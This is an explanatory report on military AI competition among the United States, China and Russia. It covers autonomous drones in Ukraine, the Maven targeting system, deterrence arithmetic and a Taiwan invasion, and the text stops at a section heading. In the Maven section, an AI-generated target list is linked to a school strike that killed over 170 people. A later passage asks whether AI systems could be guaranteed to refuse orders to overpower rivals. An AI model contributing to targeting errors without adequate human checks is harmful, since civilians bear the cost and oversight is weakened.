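# Military AI and arms competition between the United States, China and Russia

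## What military AI is, and what the United States, China and Russia are building

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of machine-learning systems in weapons, targeting, planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. These systems learn patterns from examples, such as thousands of labelled photographs of tanks, whereas older software followed rules written by programmers. The United States, China and Russia are all bringing machine learning into their armed forces, and each government cites its rivals as a reason.

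Three claims recur in the debate about this competition. The first is that AI-equipped forces deter attack, above all a Chinese attack on Taiwan and Russian attacks in Ukraine. The second is that a group of authoritarian states could use AI to gain a lasting advantage in intelligence. The third is that the competition has become an arms race, which makes war or a catastrophic accident more likely.

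"Military AI" is a loose label that covers both a drone that keeps flying towards a tank after its radio fails and a program that summarises reports for a staff officer. Most of it falls under four uses: weapons, decision support, intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

### Weapons that steer themselves or choose their targets

The simplest AI weapon is a drone with terminal guidance. A pilot steers a small explosive-laden drone using video from its camera, but enemy jamming can cut the link before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target while the video still works, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the link is lost. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian newspaper, compared the method to focus tracking in a decent camera and did not consider it a technological revolution. Ukrainian firms sell the software as a module that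 fits many kinds of drone, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such modules, has a five-stage plan for greater autonomy. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, the plan runs from terminal guidance and bombing, through navigation without satellite signals, to drones that take off, land and swarm on their own. Lawyers and diplomats care most about the step at which the machine, rather than the pilot, picks the target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, found that Russian and Ukrainian drones still needed an operator for that. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's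 National Guard described the state of the art as "task-level autonomy", in which the machine tracks, navigates or guides, one job at a time. Another developer in the article thought both armies already had more autonomy than they widely used.

A report that surfaced in June 2026 described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their own radio link, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them without any human involvement in the decision. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the claim comes from a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. It may never be confirmed, because a drone with no data link leaves few operator logs or video recordings.

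The Pentagon classifies weapons by the human's role, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a "human in the loop", attacks only targets an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" guided missiles and, by the same reasoning, terminal guidance. With a "human on the loop", the weapon chooses its targets while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon in the strict sense, with the human "out of the loop", selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated.

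American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it reaches the troops, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent military need. No international definition of autonomous weapons exists. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats that disagreement as a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into more of its weapons. As a result, observers can disagree about whether a particular drone is an autonomous weapon, and so about whether such weapons are already in use.

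### Decision support: the Maven Smart System

Decision-support software sorts data, ranks targets or drafts plans for people who then decide. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, took over as the main contractor.

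CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of how Maven works. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. After an analyst checks the label and selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

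Since late 2024, Maven has also included a large language model, a type of AI that reads and writes text. The model was Claude, from the American company Anthropic. Commanders could use it to list radar stations or missile batteries, for example, in order of importance, and to get new lists within minutes of the damage reports, as Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

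It is unclear how much difference these systems make in combat. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people from the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is the most striking public figure, but it comes from exercises rather than combat. In Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. These counts don't show how many of the targets were the right ones, or how many the Americans would have hit without AI. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported that the Pentagon gave no specific examples when asked. Most of the praise has come from officials who run the programme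 and from the company that sells it.

On the first day of the war an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps still showed it that way, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment. Officials told *The New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare considers AI's part in the strike unclear, although according to the same assessment the site had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Human error and AI could both have contributed, because software that fuses 179 sources will pass on an error in any of them and leaves people less time to notice it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, fears that approval could become "a mere formality"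 because people come to trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

### Intelligence analysis and cyber operations

Intelligence analysis uses much of the same technology to understand a rival, whether or not an attack is planned. Armed forces have long collected more data than they can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent thinking about it.

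AI is used to tackle the 97 per cent. Image models count vehicles and flag changes, while language models search archives and draft summaries. Officials say Maven now processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Some of its builders want it to do more, and a former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. A wrong interpretation may look sensible until events disprove it, whereas a colleague can check a count of tanks against the photograph.

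In cyber operations (breaking into, disrupting or defending computer networks), AI can search programs for flaws, write code that exploits them, sort stolen files and watch for intruders. Less is publicly known about this use of military AI than about the others, since a state that has found a way into a rival's network has good reason to keep it secret. Fewer rules apply to it as well. Directive 3000.09 exempts cyber capabilities, so an American program that chose and attacked networks by itself would not need the senior review that an autonomous missile needs.

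### The United States

The Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also used the name Department of War, set out its programme in a six-page memo of 9 January 2026, the "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War". In it the Department of War (2026), over the signature of Secretary Pete Hegseth, commits itself to becoming an "AI-first" force. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" come first:

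- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology firms to test ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- **Ender's Foundry** builds simulations.
- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons in hours.
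- **Project Grant** is to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure"; the memo contains little more about it.
- **GenAI.mil** gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents** automates office work.

The memo's orders on pace may matter more than its projects. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what its users intend. He offers no evidence for this claim about the risks. New frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test them. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth repeatedly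 uses the language of racing and once writes of "the AI arms race", but the unclassified text names neither China nor Russia.

Hegseth also ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to give up terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. A US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by the start of October 2026, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply AI for classified networks. Pentagon officials admit that Maven had depended on a single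 supplier's language model and that connecting another to classified systems takes a good deal of work.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's own 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

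The US National Defense Strategy of 23 January 2026 puts the homeland and the Western Hemisphere first and the balance of power with China second, according to *US National Defense Strategy* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research centre OSW. This is a step down for China, which the 2022 edition called the "pacing challenge". The new strategy describes Russia as "a persistent but manageable threat" to NATO's eastern members and does not mention Taiwan, the German broadcaster DW reported. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, who objects that the strategy ranks the threats and then implies that the United States can deal with all of them at once.

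On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' scattered drone efforts. The command aims to begin operations on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command needs an act of Congress, but the officials in charge have written that, without one, the secretary can delegate his existing powers.

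### China

Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three stages, which they call mechanization (engines and armour), informatization (networks and precision weapons) and intelligentization (AI throughout sensing, planning and fighting). Wang Ronghui set out one strand of this thinking, "dissipative warfare", in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in 2023 and again in 2025. It aims to create disorder in an enemy's military, political and economic systems faster than the enemy can restore order. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), a US Army War College article, interprets Wang as treating Western human review, certification and audit as a delay to exploit. Hegseth's memo treats much of the same procedure as a "blocker", so he and Wang agree, for opposite purposes, that the checks slow American forces down.

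China pursues military AI through military-civil fusion, a state policy that moves commercial technology into military use through standing channels. In early 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a combat vehicle that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Reuters reporting cited in *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania student project. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an arms maker can build on one without a special contract, and American export controls can therefore restrict only the chips it runs on. Those controls have pushed Chinese defence firms towards older chips, though Chinese producers aim to make 70 per cent of the semiconductor supply chain domestic by 2028.

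Other work includes software that coordinates aerial drones with ground robots, and a March 2026 exercise off Zhuhai in which unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted as a group. Unveilings and exercises are weak evidence of what units could do in a war. Grantland and colleagues quote a Brookings Institution judgement that outsiders cannot assess with high confidence how mature these systems are, or say whether the more autonomous ones are in service. Ruzic concedes that the account of China is inferred from what is visible. The article is also meant to persuade American officials to buy weapons faster, and portraying China as formidable supports that case.

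### Russia

Most of what outsiders know about Russia's programme comes from the war in Ukraine. Its best-known product is the Lancet, a loitering munition, or drone that can wait over an area before diving on a target. Open-source trackers had documented roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. Each Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, and the targets were often worth millions. ZALA, the maker, favours quantity over sophistication. According to Ruzic, its engineers respond to complaints from the front within weeks and the factory replaces a lost Lancet within days, while an American programme typically takes five to ten years from concept to deployment.

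Electronics are the weak point in Russian drone production. ZALA has used smuggled Western parts, including Jetson modules from the American company Nvidia, which are small computers that let a drone recognise images on board. When Western governments cut off the supply, output and quality fall.

It is less certain how far the Lancet selects its own targets. Ruzic writes that Russian algorithms select targets without meaningful human review. But in the one recent strike his article describes in detail, from January 2026, reconnaissance drones found a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun and sent its coordinates, and the Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that operators were still identifying targets. It is probably safer to describe the Lancet as having terminal guidance, with greater autonomy still an ambition.

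On the ground, Russian units use several narrow tools instead of one large system like Maven. Glaz extracts coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates artillery fire, and ZOV Maps shows units where they are. In 2025 Russia also began collecting video, flight data and strike results on a large scale, which can be used to train better models. That year a founder of The Fourth Law, which sells a competing product, told the Kyiv Independent that Russian drone autonomy was about a year behind Ukraine's, though he acknowledged that he probably did not know everything.

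### Strengths, measured and guessed

The American advantage lies in models and computing power. Outsiders can measure the commercial side of it fairly well, but the military share is harder to see. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference that computing power was one of the department's biggest problems, because it cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Funding for government-owned centres was still before Congress. One military figure that is available is the number of people using Maven, which rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September.

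The strength analysts most often credit to China is manufacturing. They infer it from Chinese industry as a whole, but a count of AI-equipped weapons in Chinese units would be much more useful. For Russia, trackers do at least tally Lancet strikes, though they can count only those that leave a public trace, and the 77.7 per cent hit rate is Moscow's own claim.

Combat experience is the easiest of the three to rank. Russia has fought since 2022 against an opponent that adapts as quickly as it does. The United States has 38 days of intense bombing in Iran. The figures on that campaign come from US officials, and Stanley admitted that the supply chain for a fight of 90 or 180 days is still a challenge. China's AI systems have never been in combat, so Chinese commanders and outside observers can only guess how well they would work.

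## How AI could deter an attack: the argument premise by premise

A state deters an attack by persuading the would-be attacker that not attacking is the better choice. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist who published a book on the subject in 1984, explained in an interview, *Conventional Deterrence* (2018), that the attacker compares what it hopes to gain from war with the costs and risks it expects, and holds back if the costs and risks are greater. He had in mind two large armies facing each other, with at least one side considering an attack. Most earlier writing on deterrence had dealt with nuclear weapons.

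A defender can influence that comparison in two ways. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail, for instance by lining a coast with anti-ship missiles. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm afterwards, such as bombing or sanctions, whether or not the attack succeeds. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, who named both, linked denial to the attacker's estimate of its chances and punishment to its estimate of the harm it would suffer. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, also separated deterrence, which influences an enemy's intentions in peacetime, from defence, which limits the damage once war has begun. The same weapon can do both, but it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

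*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) lists the economist Thomas Schelling's conditions for deterring an adversary with a threat. The defender must state the threat clearly, aim it at something the adversary values, make it believable, and promise not to punish the adversary if it holds back.

Denial is usually more dependable than punishment, according to McKinney and Hinck (2025) in *Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait*, published by the US Air Force's university press. An attacker can see the forces in its way, but it may doubt that the defender will carry out a threat once the fighting is over if doing so would also hurt the defender.

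### The attacker's choice in numbers

The attacker's comparison fits on one line. It attacks if

pV − C > S

Here p is the attacker's estimate of its chance of success, V is the value it puts on the prize, C is the cost it expects from fighting, win or lose, and S is the value it puts on not attacking. Denial lowers p and punishment raises C. Reassurance, such as trade or a believable promise to leave a territorial dispute as it stands, raises S.

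Suppose V is 100, C is 20 and S is 30, in whatever units the attacker uses. Attacking is then worthwhile only if 100p is more than 50, or p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6 an attack is worth 40, which is more than S, so the attacker goes ahead. If a better defence cuts p to 0.4, the value of attacking falls to 20 and the attacker is deterred.

Punishment could have the same effect by raising C from 20 to 30 or more, provided the attacker believes the threat. If the attacker fully believes a threatened penalty of 15, an attack at p = 0.6 is worth 25, which is too little to justify it. If the attacker sees only a 40 per cent chance that the defender will follow through, the penalty counts for 6, the attack is worth 34, and the attacker goes ahead.

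The p in the formula is the attacker's own estimate of its chance of success. If the defender builds a better defence in secret, the attacker still estimates p at 0.6 and attacks. The attack then fails six times in ten, which helps the defender but does not prevent the war.

Changes in S, the value of not attacking, can matter as much as changes in the military balance. An attacker that puts its chances of winning at 0.48 values an attack at 28, so it holds back while S is 30. If it comes to expect S to fall to 25, because a rival is pulling ahead or its own economy is stalling, it attacks even though neither army has changed. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, but the arithmetic shows which beliefs AI would have to change to deter an attack.

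AI can deter an attack only if five things are true. AI must improve the defence, and the attacker must be able to see the improvement. The attacker must weigh what it would lose by attacking, and must be unable to copy or counter the improvement soon. The build-up must also not provoke the attacker into striking earlier.

### AI has to help the defender more than the attacker

An invader has to move, and moving forces are easier to find than dug-in ones. AI can help a defender exploit this, with image models that detect vehicles or ships and cheap drones that keep steering towards them despite jamming. Ukraine's drones are the usual evidence, although Ukraine has used them in a war that deterrence failed to prevent.

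However, an attacker can get the same tools. Russia uses Lancet drones to hunt the defender's artillery, and the United States used Maven to find targets for a bombing campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may also speed up offence, because a tool that finds software flaws for its owner to repair will also find them for an intruder.

In cyber operations, the advantage may depend on how much each side invests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises 2019 work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When both sides invest little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra investment helps the attacker. When both invest heavily, the defender can plausibly find every flaw, so extra investment helps the defender.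 AI makes flaws easier to find and so could eventually favour defence, but only for defenders who search for flaws and repair them.

AI can also make war more tempting without improving the attacker's chances. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed security experts for the AI company OpenAI, and *AI and International Security* (2026) reports that some feared AI would lower the political cost of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. In the example, if machines replace enough soldiers to cut C from 20 to 10, an attack is worthwhile at any p above 0.4, so the attacker that held back at 0.48 now attacks. If the defender's AI then cuts p by 0.1, that only offsets the attacker's lower C.

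Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan cites, raises the further possibility that AI is better at deceiving sensors than at seeing through deception. It would then help whichever side most needs to hide, which might be a defender with scattered missile launchers or an attacker massing forces for a surprise. Whether AI favours defence therefore has no general answer, so advocates have to make the case for a particular weapon in a particular place.

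### The attacker has to see the improvement

A tank brigade deters partly because satellites can photograph it, which they cannot do with software. A drone with a guidance module looks much like one without, and a good target-recognition model takes up no more disk space than a poor one. Software leaves "nothing to weigh or count", according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Rivals can measure the footprint of computing power, but the size of a data centre is a poor guide to how its models would perform in battle.

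*Four Things to Consider on the Future of AI-enabled Deterrence* (Wilner, Babb and Davis, 2021) draws on interviews with dozens of specialists for a project that Canada's defence department funded. One of them, Joe Burton, said that Cold War deterrence worked because "we knew what a nuclear explosion looked like". The paper concluded that somebody still had to devise an AI equivalent of an open weapons test that would demonstrate the capability without giving it away.

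Past exaggeration makes unsupported claims about AI less believable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points to a history of misleading statements about AI that hid how much of the work people were doing. A rival's generals therefore have good reason to discount a press release about an "AI-first" force.

If neither side can judge the other's AI, both may expect to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. This is the case in the worked example where the defender knows that p is 0.4 and the attacker believes it is 0.6. Secret cyberattacks could widen the gap between the two sides' estimates, since a government may enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks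 are already compromised.

The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry autonomous weapons that fire on any Soviet vessel crossing the line. If Moscow believes this, the threat is very strong, because no American president can back down and the decision for war rests with the Soviet side. But Washington would have to prove that the weapons were autonomous, and Moscow might well think it was bluffing.

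Demonstrating a military capability can convince an adversary that it exists, but can also ruin it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, distinguish ordinary weapons from what they call clandestine capabilities. A new tank still works after the enemy has learned about it, but a clandestine capability depends on a weakness that the enemy has not noticed, and may be worthless once the enemy repairs it. If the United States can disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means, as press reports have alleged, explaining how would tell North Korea what to fix. The paper's title refers to Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but has not yet told anyone, so the machine cannot deter an attack.

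One suggestion is that before revealing a secret military capability, governments ask whether they have another way of doing the same job and how quickly the rival could fix the weakness it exploits. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command systems. Washington had good reason to keep it secret, because nothing could easily replace it and the Soviets could probably have repaired the flaws. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were too set in their habits to change their procedures quickly.

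Austin Long, in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), described how the United States first hid and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, tracking them gave Washington a warning of Soviet war preparations that it could hardly get elsewhere, so the US Navy guarded the secret closely. John Walker, a spy in the navy, gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines near home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the ability. They had also concluded that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quieter submarines even if the Soviets knew about the tracking, so admirals discussed it openly in Congress. A former policymaker told Long and his co-author that the aim was to convince the Soviets that they could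 not overcome the American advantage.

A government that reveals a secret capability during a crisis may make its rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and try again two years later. Long thinks revealing a capability is more useful in peacetime, when it can influence a rival's spending and plans over a longer period.

By these tests, governments will probably want to hide much of their military AI. A rival can sometimes fix a hole in its software by changing a few lines of code. Once it knows which features an image model relies on, it can change its camouflage or build better decoys. Richard Pinch, a former adviser at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, told Wilner and colleagues that openness about such methods would amount to "educating the adversary". By contrast, a rival can count cheap drones, but knowing that they exist in large numbers doesn't give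 it a quick defence against them. The hardware may therefore be the part of an AI-equipped force that deters best, while the software that makes it effective stays hidden.

Governments have tried to get around the problem by showing what a weapon can do and hiding how it works. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, described the American policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Green and Long's main example is stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while apparently feeding them false details about the technology. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This is encouraging, but parts of the account come from people who ran the deception, and the CIA's report doesn't prove that stealth made Moscow more cautious.

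Holmes (2020) of the US Naval War College, responding to Green and Long in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a state can announce an ability while keeping the technical data secret. Holmes also points out that looks can mislead. Late Soviet warships carried their missiles and antennas on deck and seemed invincible, while American ships kept better missiles inside the hull and seemed unimpressive. An AI-equipped force is even more likely to look weaker than it is. Crews who are not allowed to practise openly with a secret weapon are also likely to use it badly, so concealment has military as well as political drawbacks.

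One fair reply is that an attacker can be deterred without knowing that AI is the reason it would lose. Darek Saunders of the European border agency told Wilner and colleagues that smugglers cannot tell whether AI, good intelligence or bad luck has caught them. They may still give up a route on which they keep getting caught. But smugglers can learn this through repeated attempts, and a government planning an invasion expects to make only one. Deterrence has already failed by the time that government learns from experience.

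China can learn from other countries' wars. The Pentagon has not said what Maven contributed in Iran, which may have protected useful methods but also left Chinese planners free to believe that the bombing would have gone much the same without AI.

AI could change how long secrets last. Pruet and colleagues ask whether models will be able to infer hidden facts from public ones. They point out that AI could also make secrets last longer, since a rival may be unable to see an advance made entirely inside a data centre. They don't claim to know which effect will be stronger.

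### The attacker has to weigh costs

The formula assumes that governments weigh gains and losses carefully, and they often don't. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that statesmen's perceptions differ systematically from reality and from one another's, so a policy designed around the defender's view of the world is likely to misfire. In a crisis, a leader may also feel too committed to back down. Strategic traditions differ as well. Lonergan cites Dima Adamsky's finding that in Russian thinking deterrence continues during a war, whereas American theorists usually think it has failed once the first shot is fired.

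The argument for deterrence doesn't require governments to calculate perfectly. It requires only that a lower chance of success, p, makes a government less willing to attack, other things being equal. The harder cases are those in which other things are far from equal. Suppose the attacker values the prize at 200 instead of 100 because its leaders regard the territory as part of the nation. Attacking is then worthwhile at any p above 0.25. Cutting p from 0.6 to 0.4, which was enough to deter the attacker before, now fails even though the attacker is calculating correctly. AI can do a good deal to lower p, but it can't change how much a government wants the territory.

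Lonergan thinks that AI may also improve deterrence if it helps governments to assess one another's forces and intentions more accurately, provided that the models are reliable and the data sound. Horowitz is less sure that people will judge the tools correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he describes a common pattern in which users at first overrate a technology, then distrust it after disappointments even as it improves, and only later judge it about right.

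During the early enthusiasm, hype may help a defender by leading a potential attacker to overrate the defences it faces. Hype may equally lead the attacker to believe that its own algorithms have solved the problems that made earlier invasion plans unworkable. The attacker's perceived p then rises, and the defender may not know it.

### The attacker must not be able to copy or counter it soon

An advantage in software is likely to be shorter-lived than one in hardware. Companies publish capable models for anyone to download, spies steal others, and both sides recover each other's drones from the battlefield. Suppose the attacker responds to the improved defence by adopting AI too, raising its chance of success from 0.4 back to 0.55. An attack is then worth 35 again, and the attacker is no longer deterred, even though all the weapons the defender bought still work.

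An attacker may not need AI to deceive a defender's AI. Wilner and colleagues report that when European authorities used AI to intercept smugglers crossing the Mediterranean, the smugglers sent out misleading mobile-phone data to confuse the system. An adversary blocked in one domain may also move to another, for example from the sea to cyberspace.

One answer is that adapting takes the attacker time and money, which is itself a kind of denial. The defender can also keep adapting. A drone maker may revise its software within weeks, so a defender that updates faster than its rival can stay ahead without a lasting breakthrough. Putting technology to use quickly may matter more than inventing it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

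Large weapons cannot be adapted quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first US Columbia-class submarine. Construction formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. If AI speeds up research on detecting submarines, rivals may find weaknesses faster than shipyards can remove them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, doubts this. He expects countermeasures would defeat new detection methods even if the attacker had AI far more capable than any person. The disagreement matters most for deterrence by punishment, because submarines carry much of the threat of nuclear retaliation.

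### The build-up must not provoke an earlier attack

Announcing that a defence will be much stronger in five years may weaken deterrence by giving the attacker a reason not to wait. If p, the attacker's chance of success, is 0.6 today and the attacker expects it to fall to 0.4 once the new systems arrive, the best time to attack is before they do. McKinney argues that the current American modernisation programme in the Pacific, most of which won't arrive until the 2030s, raises the risk of attack until then.

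A build-up can also reduce S. A government that sees its rival's AI improving may conclude that peace will leave it weaker every year, the change that tipped the attacker at 0.48 into war. Pruet and colleagues, whose employer gains if governments regard AI as vital to their security, argue that a state that has fallen behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI improves gradually, but has a stronger reason to strike first if AI improves in sudden jumps that could give the leader a decisive advantage. Whether this incentive could lead to an attack on the leader's AI industry is a separate argument, as is the wider security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other.

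The usual reply is that a defender can reassure its rival by favouring weapons that could stop an invasion but not carry one out, buying those it can field quickly, and making clear that it has no plans to change the status quo. McKinney and Hinck look for measures of this kind and reject some more dramatic steps, such as placing American troops on Taiwan, because they would make conflict more likely.

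But AI makes reassurance harder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could guarantee that its AI systems lack the ability to overpower rivals, or would refuse to do so even if their operators asked. It concludes that rivals would find either guarantee extremely hard to verify, partly because they could never rule out other, secret systems. Lonergan sees a similar trade-off in autonomous weapons. Machines that retaliate without waiting for orders make a threat more believable, but the rival may then doubt that anyone could call them off if it complied.

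### How anyone could tell that deterrence had worked

It is reasonable to infer from a war that deterrence failed, but peace is much weaker evidence that it succeeded, because a state may refrain from attacking for reasons unrelated to the defender's weapons. It may never have meant to attack, or it may have feared nuclear war or the loss of its export markets. *Comparing Deterrence in Europe and Asia* (2021), from HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, describes how much of the policy debate nonetheless assumes that war means deterrence has failed and peace means it has succeeded.

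Simulations and war games can estimate how a new defence would change the outcome of a battle, but not whether a foreign government believes the estimate. Changes in a rival's behaviour are somewhat better evidence. When the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home, they showed that they had learned of the American tracking and took it seriously. But the move doesn't show that the tracking stopped them from doing anything they had intended to do.

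The best evidence is a record of leaders who wanted to attack, examined the defences and decided against it. McKinney and Hinck's volume describes such a case. In 1944 American planners considered invading Taiwan, then under Japanese rule, in an operation called Causeway. Declassified papers show that they estimated they would need at least 2.5 attackers for each defender, and perhaps as many as five. They found that they lacked both the troops and the supplies, and did not invade. The United States was already at war with Japan, so this was not deterrence in the usual sense, but deterrence by denial relies on attackers reasoning as these planners did.

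No comparable record exists for AI. Horowitz writes that it is hard to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect stability between nuclear powers. To show that AI had deterred an attack, historians would need papers in which a government gave the defender's drones or software, or at least the losses it expected from them, as a reason for not attacking. Governments seldom publish such papers while the rivalry continues. A failure of deterrence would be easier to recognise, since an attack on a defender whose AI the attacker had seen and understood would be strong evidence against the argument.

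## Whether drones and AI can deter an invasion of Taiwan

Deterrence by denial looks most promising around Taiwan, because an invader would have to cross about 170 kilometres of sea. China's government claims the island as its territory, has never ruled out taking it by force, and has spent three decades building armed forces that could attempt an invasion. The best-known proposal for stopping them is to attack the invasion fleet with tens of thousands of cheap drones, a plan its advocates call the "hellscape".

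### What an invasion would take

In war games, an invasion begins with hacking and jamming. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) tries to blind Taiwan's satellites and cut its networks, then fires thousands of missiles at aircraft, radars and headquarters. Next the fleet crosses the strait, and troops who get ashore must fight their way off the beaches, through mountain passes and into Taipei. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) describe this sequence in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and argue that Taiwan should concentrate its defense on the crossing and the landing.

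An invading army would cross the sea with thousands of soldiers packed into a few large targets. The big amphibious ships would stop well offshore and launch smaller landing craft, which have guns but little protection against air attack. Because Taiwan has few beaches that suit a large landing, these craft would come in waves of about 20, each taking roughly ten minutes to cover the last five kilometres. The ships would then have to go back for more loads many times. Aircraft cannot carry enough ammunition and fuel to replace the ships, so the army would depend on the sea route even after a successful landing.

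China would need to move tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of troops. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite a 2022 estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships could land 19,000 in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy in 1944, some of them by air.

### The hellscape, layer by layer

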